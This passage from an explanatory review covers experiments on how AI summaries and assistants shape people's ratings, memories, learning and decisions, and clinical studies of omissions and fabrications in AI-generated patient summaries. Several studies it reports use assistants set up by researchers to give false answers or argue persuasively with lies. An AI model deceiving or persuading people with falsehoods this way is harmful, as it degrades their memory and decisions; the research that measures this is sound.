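The reviews influenced people about equally whether they came before or after the summary, and when the two disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. Showing the summary first should therefore matter most for readers who don't go on to the reviews. Wang and colleagues point out that Google and Amazon tend to show the summary first, and that many people who see one in a search never click on the results below it.

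After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, but by Wang and colleagues' measure the summary influenced them more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much summaries affect them. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

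The measure probably exaggerates the problem, because it favours whichever text comes first. If a negative summary lowers a rating from 4 to 2 and negative reviews then leave it at 2, the measure attributes the whole change to the summary, even though the reviews alone would have had the same effect. Participants also ranked helpfulness, which isn't quite the same as influence. Someone can change her mind after reading a summary and still reasonably call the reviews more helpful because they confirm it in more detail. Still, the ranking is a reason for caution when evaluating a summary by asking users whether they relied on it.

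All the summaries for a product had the same length and structure, and every participant also read the reviews. The experiment therefore tested tone and order, but not what happens when an accurate summary replaces the reviews. It suggests that readers can tolerate a good deal of contradiction. Judging by their comments, participants felt they had enough information in 89.3 percent of cases when the summary and reviews agreed, and in 80.6 percent when they conflicted.

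### Memory of an event

A false statement can also affect people who saw the event for themselves. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) recounts a classic experiment by Loftus and Palmer, in which people watched a film of a car accident and then estimated how fast the cars were going. Their estimates varied with the verb used in the question, such as "collided", "bumped" or "hit".

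Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested whether an AI summary can change what people remember of an event, in a study they are due to present at a conference in October 2026. Participants watched a 25-second animation in which a car came to a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, turned and hit a pedestrian. One to two days later, they read a description of the scene written with ChatGPT, in which the researchers had either kept the right sign or swapped it for the other one. Participants then answered questions from their memory of the video. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* reports that 83.6 percent of those who had read the right sign correctly remembered which sign was in the video, compared with 44.8 percent of those who had read the wrong one.

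The 39-point gap overstates the harm done by the false detail, because the accurate description also reminded its readers of the right sign. A third group, given a description that didn't mention the sign, would have shown how many people remembered it unaided. If 70 percent of that group had remembered it, for example, the false description would have lowered that share by 25 points and the accurate one would have raised it by about 14.

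Participants remembered other omitted details well. Хусаинов (2026), in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, reports that 96.6 percent remembered that the accident happened in daylight, which the description didn't mention, and that participants answered 91.4 percent of questions about minor details correctly. Omitting a detail seems not to erase it from the memory of a person who was there, but an insurer who only reads the summary has no such memory to rely on.

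Omission was the most common fault when Sim and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini to describe the two animations. The models left out about half of the details the researchers considered central, and 19 of 20 summaries failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Two short animations are too few to estimate an error rate for either product. But the researchers measured how a different fault affected memory, the wrong sign, which they had planted themselves.

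The design probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary reading. According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, participants read one sentence per page and had to wait at least a second before moving on, and later information tends to have more influence once the original memory has faded. A misleading summary had a much smaller effect in another experiment. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared summaries with chatbots that slipped false details into a conversation. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than those in the control and honest groups, but the difference could have been chance. The misleading chatbot had the largest effect.

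Eiger told The National (*AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says*, 2026) that she worries about police departments using video summaries without rigorous testing. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false report impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Both groups read an AI-generated report, so the difference must be due to the false information rather than the use of AI or the report format.

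Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards, asking readers to actively look for errors and showing them footage from an officer's body camera. Both were largely effective. Disclosing that AI wrote a text seems to protect people much less. Among participants in Sim and colleagues' experiment whose description gave the wrong sign, 46.3 percent of those who knew the text came from AI remembered the right one, compared with 43.4 percent of those who believed a professional transcriber had written it. With roughly 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten points, but a strong protective effect would have been visible.

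The two safeguards help readers find the particular error, while a label gives them a general reason for doubt. Both safeguards have drawbacks. Participants who looked for errors had read an accurate account the day before, so they had something to compare the report with. A prosecutor who gets only the report would have to look for contradictions within it. Watching the footage solves that problem, but it takes up the time that an automatic report saves.

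### Learning facts from AI summaries

Summaries can also help people learn. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 193 people read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a blog post by university experts or in a text by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT readers then answered more factual questions correctly, by about half a standard deviation.

This first experiment favoured ChatGPT. Karell and colleagues had given it the test questions and answers to make sure that its text contained the necessary facts, while the experts had written their post without knowing the questions. A second experiment, with about 1,900 people, was fairer. It added a student protest movement of 1968 and compared ChatGPT's texts with Wikipedia articles, using questions that readers could answer from either. The advantage of ChatGPT's texts was the same size, and it remained when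 participants knew that AI had written them.

Shortening does not explain why people remembered more from the AI texts, because Karell and colleagues edited the Wikipedia articles to the same length. The reason may be that the AI texts had shorter sentences and scored better on standard measures of readability, but the texts covered only two events, which is too few to be sure. The experiments also tested people immediately after reading, so the advantage might fade within days. Whether 500 clear words teach more than the whole Wikipedia article surely depends on what the reader needs to know.

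In the second experiment, participants who read versions that ChatGPT had written from a conservative or liberal point of view also remembered more facts than the Wikipedia readers. Karell and colleagues take this as evidence that slant doesn't undermine factual learning, provided the text includes the facts. But a reader might correctly recall how many workers went on strike and still come away with a one-sided view of whether the strike was justified. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that slanted summaries do have that effect.

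### Adjusting to an assistant that is often wrong

In practice, people use the same tool many times and might learn how far to trust it. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people to answer questions about short online videos in three rounds. One group had only the videos. A second group could also ask an AI assistant with access to the videos. For a third group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds and then, without warning, started giving plausible but false answers.

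Unusually, the experiment measured both the benefit of correct answers and the harm from false ones. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points, and the deceptive one lowered it by 29 to 32 points, to about 20 percent. Among those who had watched it, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points and the deceptive one lowered it by 5 to 9. People with AI assistance also finished about 10 percent faster with videos under a minute and 25 percent faster with longer ones.

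For someone who skips the video, the possible gain and loss in accuracy are about equal, so the assistant would help her if it was right more than about half the time. Most useful products would probably be right that often on simple questions. The balance can be worse in other settings. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading AI explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy among 111 medical students, while correct ones brought no significant gain.

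Watching the video seems to offer good protection, but participants chose whether to watch it, and those who did may have been more careful in general. More troublingly, participants rated their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, including when the assistant was deceiving them. A supervisor who asked staff to recheck only the answers they felt unsure about would miss most of the errors.

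Møller and colleagues gave participants only one round to notice the change. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people more chances to adjust. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer.

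In one experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with an assistant, which helped them judge the assistant, but only up to a point. In the fifth conversation, an assistant that had always been right changed students' answers 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one that had been right half the time and 61 percent for one that had been wrong all four times. These figures are high because Jones and colleagues had picked the question each student felt least sure about, and people were harder to persuade when they started out confident.

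In a second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the assistant's record made no clear difference to how persuasive it was. In the paper's overall figures, people with feedback followed the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without feedback, they followed the reliable one 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. The instructions had told everyone that the assistant might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but this general warning, like the AI label in the memory experiment, was not enough.

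The students also couldn't rely on false arguments sounding weaker. In the first experiment's final conversations, the assistant persuaded them in 82 percent of cases when it argued for a false answer and 76 percent when it argued for a true one, a difference well within the range of chance. Jones and colleagues had told the model, GPT-4.5, to argue as persuasively as it could and allowed it to lie. An ordinary summary isn't written to be as persuasive as possible, and it can't answer a reader's objections. The researchers also tested a one-line message that just named an answer, and it was much less persuasive than a conversation. A summary is probably more persuasive than that message but less persuasive than a conversation.

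The result on feedback probably applies more directly to summaries, because people who read a summary to save time rarely see the source afterwards. An evening scan may show the emergency doctor that her patient had a clot. But unless she then reads page 12 of the record, she won't know that the summary left out the earlier clot, and she will have no reason to trust the next summary less.

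## Experiments on rearranging evidence instead of shortening it

A display that keeps everything in the source helps a busy doctor only if she can find what matters in time. Designers have therefore looked for forms that people can take in quickly, such as shapes, lists of arguments and diagrams. Some researchers measured how these layouts affected people's decisions, while others recorded only people's reactions. The difference matters because people often prefer the layout that helps them less.

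### Turning a physical law into a shape

The oldest of these approaches comes from industrial control rooms. In 1992, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out the theory of ecological interface design. The designer first works out the rules a system must obey, such as physical laws and equipment limits, and then draws the display so that an operator can see when something breaks them. Vicente and Rasmussen were especially concerned with faults that no designer had foreseen, which have no alarm or written procedure.

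Take a water tank with a pipe in and a pipe out. The constraint is

change in volume per second = inflow − outflow

An ordinary panel shows a water tank's inflow, outflow and level as three numbers. An ecological display could mark the inflow on a horizontal scale above the tank and the outflow on a matching scale below it, with a line joining the two marks. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay still. When more water enters than leaves, the line leans to one side and the level should rise. If the tank springs a leak while both meters read 10 litres a second, the line is vertical but the level falls, and the operator can see at once that water is going somewhere it shouldn't. The ordinary panel gives her the same readings, but she has to subtract one flow from the other and remember what the level was a minute ago.

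Researchers tested the idea for years on a simulated plant with two heated tanks. In his 2002 review, *Ecological Interface Design: Progress and Challenges*, Vicente concluded that ecological displays improved performance on problem-solving tasks, compared with the displays then usual in industry. These experiments mostly measured how well people ran the plant or diagnosed faults, so they are evidence about decisions. In 2008, Burns and colleagues tested ecological displays with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. They measured the operators' awareness of what was happening, and the displays helped most with events that nobody had anticipated.

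Ecological displays often include quantities that the ordinary display leaves out, so some of the benefit may come from the extra information rather than the way it is shown. The method also needs a known rule relating the quantities, so that the display can draw it. A hospital could show a patient's fluid balance in the same way as the tank, with litres given at the top and litres passed at the bottom, but it couldn't show the link between a stopped blood thinner and shortness of breath this way, because no equation relates them.

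### Asking for an answer or keeping the data in view

Most factory managers now use dashboards, which show many charts and figures at once. A chatbot connected to the same data shows only what the manager asks for. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested both with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used either a dashboard or a chatbot built on GPT-4o to complete three tasks about a simulated factory. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The harder tasks required combining more pieces of information.

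| Task | Average score, chatbot | Average score, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Only the differences in the easiest task are clearly larger than chance would produce. Managers with the chatbot reported less mental effort in all three tasks, including the hardest, where they did no better than managers without it. The gap in reported effort more than halved between the easiest task and the hardest.

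Figliè and colleagues suggest that a conversation suits a single question, while comparing several things is easier when they all stay in view. That is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard users may simply have learned their way around by the end. The harder tasks also had more than one defensible answer, and the scores measure agreement with the researchers' solution. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted some of the task's wording into the chat and finished about a minute faster on average than the others, but real problems seldom come with a ready-made question to paste. GPT-4o is an old model by now, though, and a current one might do more of the comparing itself.

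The two groups were about equally willing to act on what they had learned from their tool alone, but chatbot users were more willing than dashboard users to act after checking the result with another tool. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), found a stronger preference. In it, 20 people, most of them computer science students, used both tools. Asked which they would choose when speed was important, 15 picked the chatbot and 3 the dashboard. When they needed to be confident, 18 picked the dashboard and nobody picked the chatbot alone. Several said they wanted to see the underlying values. But the data on the dashboard wasn't always easy to get to, as one participant zoomed in on a machine and couldn't find the way back.

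### Evidence for and against each possibility

Many decision aids give a recommendation and then explain it, so users see the conclusion before the evidence. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 for an alternative he called evaluative AI. The user names a possible explanation or option, and the software shows the evidence for and against it without recommending anything.

A doctor seeing the man in the emergency department could ask about heart failure and see the weak pumping and the two earlier admissions on one side, and the diuretic he already takes on the other. If she then asked about a clot, she would see the old clot next to the recently stopped blood thinner, because both are relevant to that question.

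Software needs some way to decide which side a fact belongs on. One method, called weight of evidence, compares how common the fact is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false:

weight = log₂ [P(fact if hypothesis is true) / P(fact if hypothesis is false)]

Suppose that 40 percent of breathless patients with a clot have recently stopped a blood thinner, compared with 5 percent of those without one. The ratio is 8 and the weight is 3, so the fact counts in favour of a clot. A fact half as common among patients with a clot as among those without one would have a weight of −1 and count against a clot.

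Le, Miller and colleagues tested a display built on this method in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who used it made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation, and they relied less on the AI. They were also slightly more likely than those with a recommendation to disagree with the AI when it was right. Because the experiment measured decision quality, it is better evidence for evaluative AI than a survey of users would be, but it doesn't show how the method would work in a hospital.

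Two practical problems remain. A doctor who never thinks of a clot won't ask about one, so the software has to suggest possibilities, and its choice of suggestions can steer her. Long lists can also mislead by showing related findings separately. Weak pumping and two admissions for breathlessness may all be signs of the same failing heart, but they take up three lines, and a reader who counts lines will think the case for heart failure is stronger than it is. Software that adds up the weights of the findings will also overstate the case unless it allows for the overlap.

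### How separate pieces of evidence change a doctor's reasoning

Sivaraman and colleagues looked at how doctors use such evidence, one piece at a time, and called each piece a reasoning cue. They observed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The main choices were fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, and diuretics. Each doctor had an AI display for three of the four patients. The software produced the cues by finding the 100 most similar patients in past records.

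| Cue | Effect on the doctors' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shares with similar patients | None that the researchers observed |
| Features that are unusual for similar patients | Doctors looked again at signs that seemed to conflict |
| Risk of death or of needing a blood-pressure drug | A high or low risk could confirm a plan; a middling one led doctors to gather more information |
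| Whether the risk differed between treatments | A difference helped them choose; no difference reassured them that several plans were reasonable |
| How often other doctors had used a treatment | A common choice was reassuring, and a rare one led to second thoughts |
| Whether most other doctors had chosen the same plan | Agreement could tip a close decision; disagreement suggested there was no single right answer |
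| Mention of a treatment, without advice | Doctors considered treatments they might have overlooked |
| A recommended treatment | Doctors accepted it, adapted it or worked out why they disagreed |

Mentioning a treatment had a large effect. One patient, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. All the AI displays for his case mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered giving diuretics and 9 of those gave them. Only 1 of the 6 doctors who had no AI considered them. A display can therefore influence a decision through the options it lists, even if it recommends none of them.

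For a woman in her sixties, the cue about unusual features flagged a history of heart valve disease, normally a reason to limit fluids. Her latest heart scan, however, showed no current valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag spent extra time on the contradiction and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. It is unclear which group was right, because Sivaraman and colleagues recorded how the doctors reasoned and what they found useful, and deliberately left the quality of the decisions to later studies.

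That gap matters most for the comparisons between treatments. Several doctors liked these because they came from real patients, and one called such statistics "true data". But doctors don't assign treatments at random, so a comparison of 100 similar patients can look like the result of a trial when it only describes who received what. For two of the patients, the display suggested that the best outcome came from giving neither fluids nor blood-pressure drugs, and many participants disagreed. One likely reason for the odd result is that doctors withhold these treatments from patients who are less ill and would have done well anyway.

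### Making users think before they see advice

Some doctors in the sepsis study wanted to form their own impression before they looked at the AI's advice. Designers can require this with cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think for themselves before they accept advice. The software might ask users for their own answer first, make them wait, or show the advice only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three methods with 199 people. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice. But people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

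Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six ways of supporting a decision. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. For each question, they answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and finally received one of six additions, depending on their group:

- an explanation in words;
- a picture of what the AI had paid attention to;
- the AI's confidence;
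- a place to enter their own confidence;
- questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect;
- a chart of their own and the AI's past performance.

Chen and colleagues class the last four as cognitive forcing, which is a loose use of the term because a confidence figure doesn't make anyone stop and think. Answering alone fits the definition best, and every group did that, but it gave limited protection. By Chen and colleagues' counts, when the AI made a wrong suggestion after a person had answered correctly, the person abandoned the correct answer in 94 of 203 cases. Overall, the suggestions raised accuracy only from about 65 to 68 percent, although the AI was right 77.5 percent of the time. People might have switched even more often without answering first, but the experiment can't test this because no group skipped that step.

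It is also hard to say which additions improved decisions. The paper's abstract and its detailed results both list the AI's confidence, but the abstract adds explanations in words and the performance chart, while the detailed results add the picture. The reflective questions, which come closest to making people think harder, didn't clearly improve accuracy. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Chen and colleagues also seem to have compared each group with its own earlier answers, and a clear gain in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't prove that the first method is better.

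### When a layout looks better reasoned than it is

A diagram with labelled boxes and arrows looks like careful reasoning whether or not the reasoning is sound. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such diagrams help people judge an AI's arguments. They gave 204 people either word puzzles, such as working out when someone could have visited a park, or picture puzzles with a pattern to complete. Participants answered each puzzle, read an AI's reasoning and could then change their answer. Half read the reasoning as text with headings and bullet points. The others saw it as a graph, with short statements in boxes, coloured lines for support and objection, and the full wording shown when they hovered over a box. The software made both versions from the same argument, so the comparison isolates the effect of layout unusually well.

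In 5 of the 15 puzzles, the AI argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how the graph changed people's responses compared with the text. Some figures combine effects that Wang and colleagues report.

| Change with the graph | Word puzzles | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 14 points less often | 11 points more often (may be chance) |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 3 points more often (may be chance) | 19 points more often |
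| Accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones | 3 points more often (may be chance) | 17 points less often |
| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |

With word puzzles, the graph helped people catch errors only when the puzzles were hard, and it mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, the same group that benefited most from cognitive forcing. Its overall effect on decisions was small, perhaps because it also made people a little too suspicious. Whether the graph improves decisions overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the estimates in the table are right, it would stop improving them once fewer than about 15 percent of the AI's arguments were wrong.

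The graph probably worked better with words than with pictures because the errors tended to differ between the two kinds of puzzle. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues examined 60 graphs that argued for wrong answers. Half drew a false conclusion from valid evidence, mostly in word puzzles, and a reader can spot this error by following the arrows. Another 43 percent contained false evidence, especially in picture puzzles. To check a claim about a picture, a reader has to look at the picture, and a graph of statements doesn't make that easier.

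With picture puzzles, people rated the graph more engaging and helpful than the text and spent 28 seconds on each puzzle instead of 37, but they made worse decisions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the graph's structure made people feel they understood the reasoning, so they checked it less, and that it made flawed reasoning more credible. The first part fits the ratings and the shorter times. The evidence for the second part is weaker, because about three quarters of the decline in decision quality came from people rejecting correct arguments. If the graph had made every argument more convincing, people would have accepted more of the correct ones too. Some of them may have been confused.

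The experiment gives developers a strong reason not to choose a layout by asking users which one they like. In word puzzles, people were less satisfied with the graph and found it less usable, even though it helped them catch errors. A developer who chose by user satisfaction would have picked the worse format for both kinds of puzzle.

Omissions are harder to spot than false steps, because a graph has no box for a fact that the software left out. In a graph about the man in the emergency department, every arrow could be a reasonable step toward a diagnosis of heart failure, and readers could use links to the record to confirm the contents of each box, but nothing would show that the old clot was missing.

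## Studies of clinicians and of tools in daily use

Hospitals already give doctors AI summaries of patient records as part of ordinary work. Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use, reports that people used its summary feature more than 16 million times a month as of February 2026 (Heymann, 2026). The published studies are small by comparison, and several involve only about ten doctors. They also differ in who looked for errors and how thoroughly, which greatly affects how many errors they report.

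### Errors that users report and errors that checkers find

Ten doctors at UC San Diego tested Epic's summaries of patient notes in August and September 2024, before the hospital released the tool to staff. Six worked in emergency medicine and four in primary care. They used the tool on recent patients' records and rated 208 summaries, 133 of them positively. They also commented on 147 summaries, and two specialists in medical software sorted the comments by type. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports 71 remarks that praised the content, 46 about missing information, 20 about confusing passages and 5 about fabricated or wrong statements.

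Missing information came up about nine times as often as fabricated or wrong information. One summary didn't mention that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarised. Another left out a severe premenstrual disorder for which the patient had changed her medication. The doctor who noticed wondered whether the model tends to overlook women's symptoms, but one case isn't enough to tell. Other summaries included too much. One for a colonoscopy patient listed bunions, chicken pox and infertility. The tool used the same instructions in every department, and Kahl and colleagues think this explains some of the omissions, because emergency doctors and family doctors need different facts about the same patient.

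One of the five errors concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. According to the doctor who spotted it, the narrowing was "severe" in the cardiologist's note but "moderate" in the summary. Kahl and colleagues seem to describe the opposite change in their discussion of the case, but the doctor's comment is more direct evidence. Severe narrowing is often a reason to replace the valve, while doctors usually just monitor moderate narrowing, so someone who relied on this summary could have delayed an operation that the patient needed.

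The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only about 6,000 words at a time, including the summary. The median emergency chart that Patterson and colleagues measured was roughly ten times as long. Twenty-seven remarks were complaints about this or similar technical limits. Current models can process far more text, so length limits should cause fewer omissions now. But a higher limit wouldn't have helped the transplant patient, because the relevant note was already in the tool's input.

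The doctors also commented only on what they noticed, and nobody checked every summary against the notes, so the true number of omissions was probably higher.

A pilot at Stanford also relied on users' reports, but under real working conditions. For ten weeks from August 2025, 11 doctors on a 24-bed hospital unit received a secure email every morning with a draft summary of each patient's stay (Stanford University, 2026). They could use or ignore the drafts. The system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 1,274 summaries for 384 discharges, and doctors used its text in 219 of them. They gave feedback on 100 summaries, of which TechTarget reports that 25 percent had omissions, 20 percent had inaccuracies and 2 percent had fabrications. Doctors had used 88 of these 100 summaries, so the feedback covers few of the drafts they ignored, which may have been worse.

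Researchers who checked summaries more systematically found many more fabrications. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) assessed summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, section by section. Only a third of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors. Most errors had little potential for harm (the average score was 0.57 on a scale up to 7), but three could have caused permanent harm or worse.

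Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York. The researchers studied 706 summaries that an Epic tool generated in seven hospitals. They built software that split each summary into single claims and flagged suspected fabrications. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on 5 more, where its results matched doctors' judgements on 96.95 percent of 295 claims. They then ran it on the other 671 summaries.

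| Study | Who looked for errors | Omissions | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | Ten doctors trying out the tool | 46 remarks on 147 summaries | 5 remarks, including other errors |
| Stanford pilot (TechTarget) | Doctors using the drafts on their unit | 25% of summaries | 2% of summaries |
| *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* | The researchers, section by section | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
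| Mount Sinai preprint (Yesil Science) | Software that doctors had checked on five summaries | Tool used 5.8% of available notes on average | 11.79% of 40,452 claims |

The Mount Sinai figure amounts to about seven flagged claims in an average summary of 60. A flag doesn't prove that a claim was made up, although Yesil Science takes the figure to mean that the tool had made up nearly one fact in eight. Assuming the detector and the doctors disagreed equally often on the other summaries, the true share of errors would be about 9 percent if every disagreement was a false alarm and about 15 percent if every one was an error the detector missed. Five summaries are also too few to be confident that the detector works equally well on 671.

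Even at 9 percent, a typical summary would contain several fabrications, but the doctors in San Diego and at Stanford seldom reported any. The studies used different models and different kinds of patients, which may explain some of the difference. Doctors who read a summary to save time also have little reason to check each line, and may not report small errors. A low number of reports from users is therefore weak evidence that fabrications are rare.

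The Mount Sinai tool used only 5.8 percent of the available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. In the median emergency chart of 359 notes, that would be about 21. The percentage doesn't measure how much useful information the tool missed, because hospital notes repeat one another and a good discharge letter can cover a whole stay. But when a tool uses so few notes, the choice of notes largely determines what a doctor sees. If a tool read only the latest cardiology letters for the man in the emergency department, its summary could be faithful to those letters and still omit the old clot and the stopped blood thinner.

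When the tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs. Many of the differences may be trivial, but two doctors on the same ward could read different accounts of one patient. In a survey, 97.8 percent of clinicians found the tool easy to use, while 45.9 percent felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. The detector's results seem to support the more cautious clinicians.

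### Comparisons with doctors' summaries

Doctors make mistakes in summaries too, so an error rate for an AI tool is hard to interpret without one for the people it would replace. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries from doctors and AI for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Reviewers rated them about equally good and had no overall preference. The AI summaries contained more errors, mostly omissions and inaccuracies, although the reviewers considered few of them harmful.

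The doctors' summaries were just as likely as the AI ones to contain fabrications, according to Healthcare Innovation. The researchers suggest that some of these statements may have been true, based on things the doctor knew but nobody had put in the notes. A comparison with the record would count such a statement as an error even if it made the summary more useful. An AI tool that reads only the record can't add such knowledge, so a hospital that replaces doctors' summaries with AI ones may lose it.

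A Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries before it put its AI tool into routine use. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the doctors' summaries were slightly more complete and the AI's slightly more concise, and the total scores did not differ clearly. But both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5 percent of cases and the AI summary in 85.3 percent. Average scores can be similar even when one set contains more bad summaries, which are the ones most likely to mislead someone.

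More recent results are better for AI. *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*, a November 2026 UA.News article relaying a report by News-Medical, described a comparison of AI and doctor-written summaries at Stony Brook University. The summaries covered 60 complicated hospital stays of 7 to 21 days. Reviewers preferred the AI summary for 95 percent of the stays and found fewer omissions in the AI summaries. This is plausible for long stays, because a busy doctor has more to read and can more easily miss something. Clinicians had also helped design the system around what doctors need to know after a patient goes home. However, the 95 percent figure measures only preference, and both kinds of summary contained errors.

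### What doctors miss when they check a draft

Hospitals usually expect a doctor to correct an AI draft before it enters the record. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department that measured which errors doctors missed. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either a discharge document that staff assembled from a standard template or one drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

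Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but they caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly. The final documents still contained 20 of these 44 errors.

An invented symptom probably stands out to a doctor who has just examined the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it comes from something a colleague wrote and usually makes medical sense. In a note about a child with a fever, for example, "OM" could mean an ear infection (otitis media) or a bone infection (osteomyelitis). If the draft spells out the wrong one, the next doctor can't tell that the original was ambiguous.

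None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that raters considered seriously consequential. Only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, however, so the true rate of such errors in AI-assisted records could still be as high as about 5 percent. Families in both groups understood what had happened about equally well, but almost a quarter of the children were missing from the analysis. This could have hidden a difference if more families dropped out of one group for reasons connected with the documents.

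A low number of edits can also make AI drafts look better than they are. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) covers summaries of 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health. Residents (doctors still in specialist training) edited the AI summaries less than those written by doctors. But senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

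This result is consistent with automation bias, but fluent drafts also need fewer wording changes, so some of the difference in editing may be unrelated to trust. Comparing the errors in each draft with those in the final version, as in the paediatric trial, is more informative.

Doctors have less information for judging a summary when it concerns research instead of their own patient. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes a study of 20 emergency doctors and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals. Each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made deliberately false ones with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on the claims in 31 of 40 readings of true abstracts and 23 of 40 readings of false ones. They may have had some ability to tell the two apart, but the sample is so small that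 the difference could be due to chance.

The study doesn't establish Yesil's claim that polished writing is to blame, because it had no badly written abstracts for comparison. Doctors also rated the grammar about the same whether or not they would act on the abstract. They gave higher marks for accuracy and structure to the abstracts they would act on, but people naturally rate a text as more accurate if they believe it. A simpler explanation is that a false medical claim with a plausible reason is hard to recognise from the abstract alone. The doctors were also answering a survey, and might well look for the original study before changing how they treat a patient.

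### Time saved and time doctors think they saved

The strongest practical argument for AI summaries is that they save time. Doctors tend to believe this, but measurements only weakly support it.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes software that wrote summaries for patients admitted to a Boston hospital with heart failure. The software searched the notes for items on a checklist, such as past measurements of how well the heart pumps, then turned these into a summary with a list of the source notes at the end. Eight doctors answered 19 questions about each patient's heart failure, using only the full record for some patients and both the record and the summary for others.

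The eight doctors took 9.45 minutes per patient on average with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from saving almost three minutes to adding about one. Their answers were 86.7 percent correct with the summary and 88.1 percent without, a difference that could also be due to chance. Still, seven of the eight said the summaries would save them time, and all eight said they would be likely to use them.

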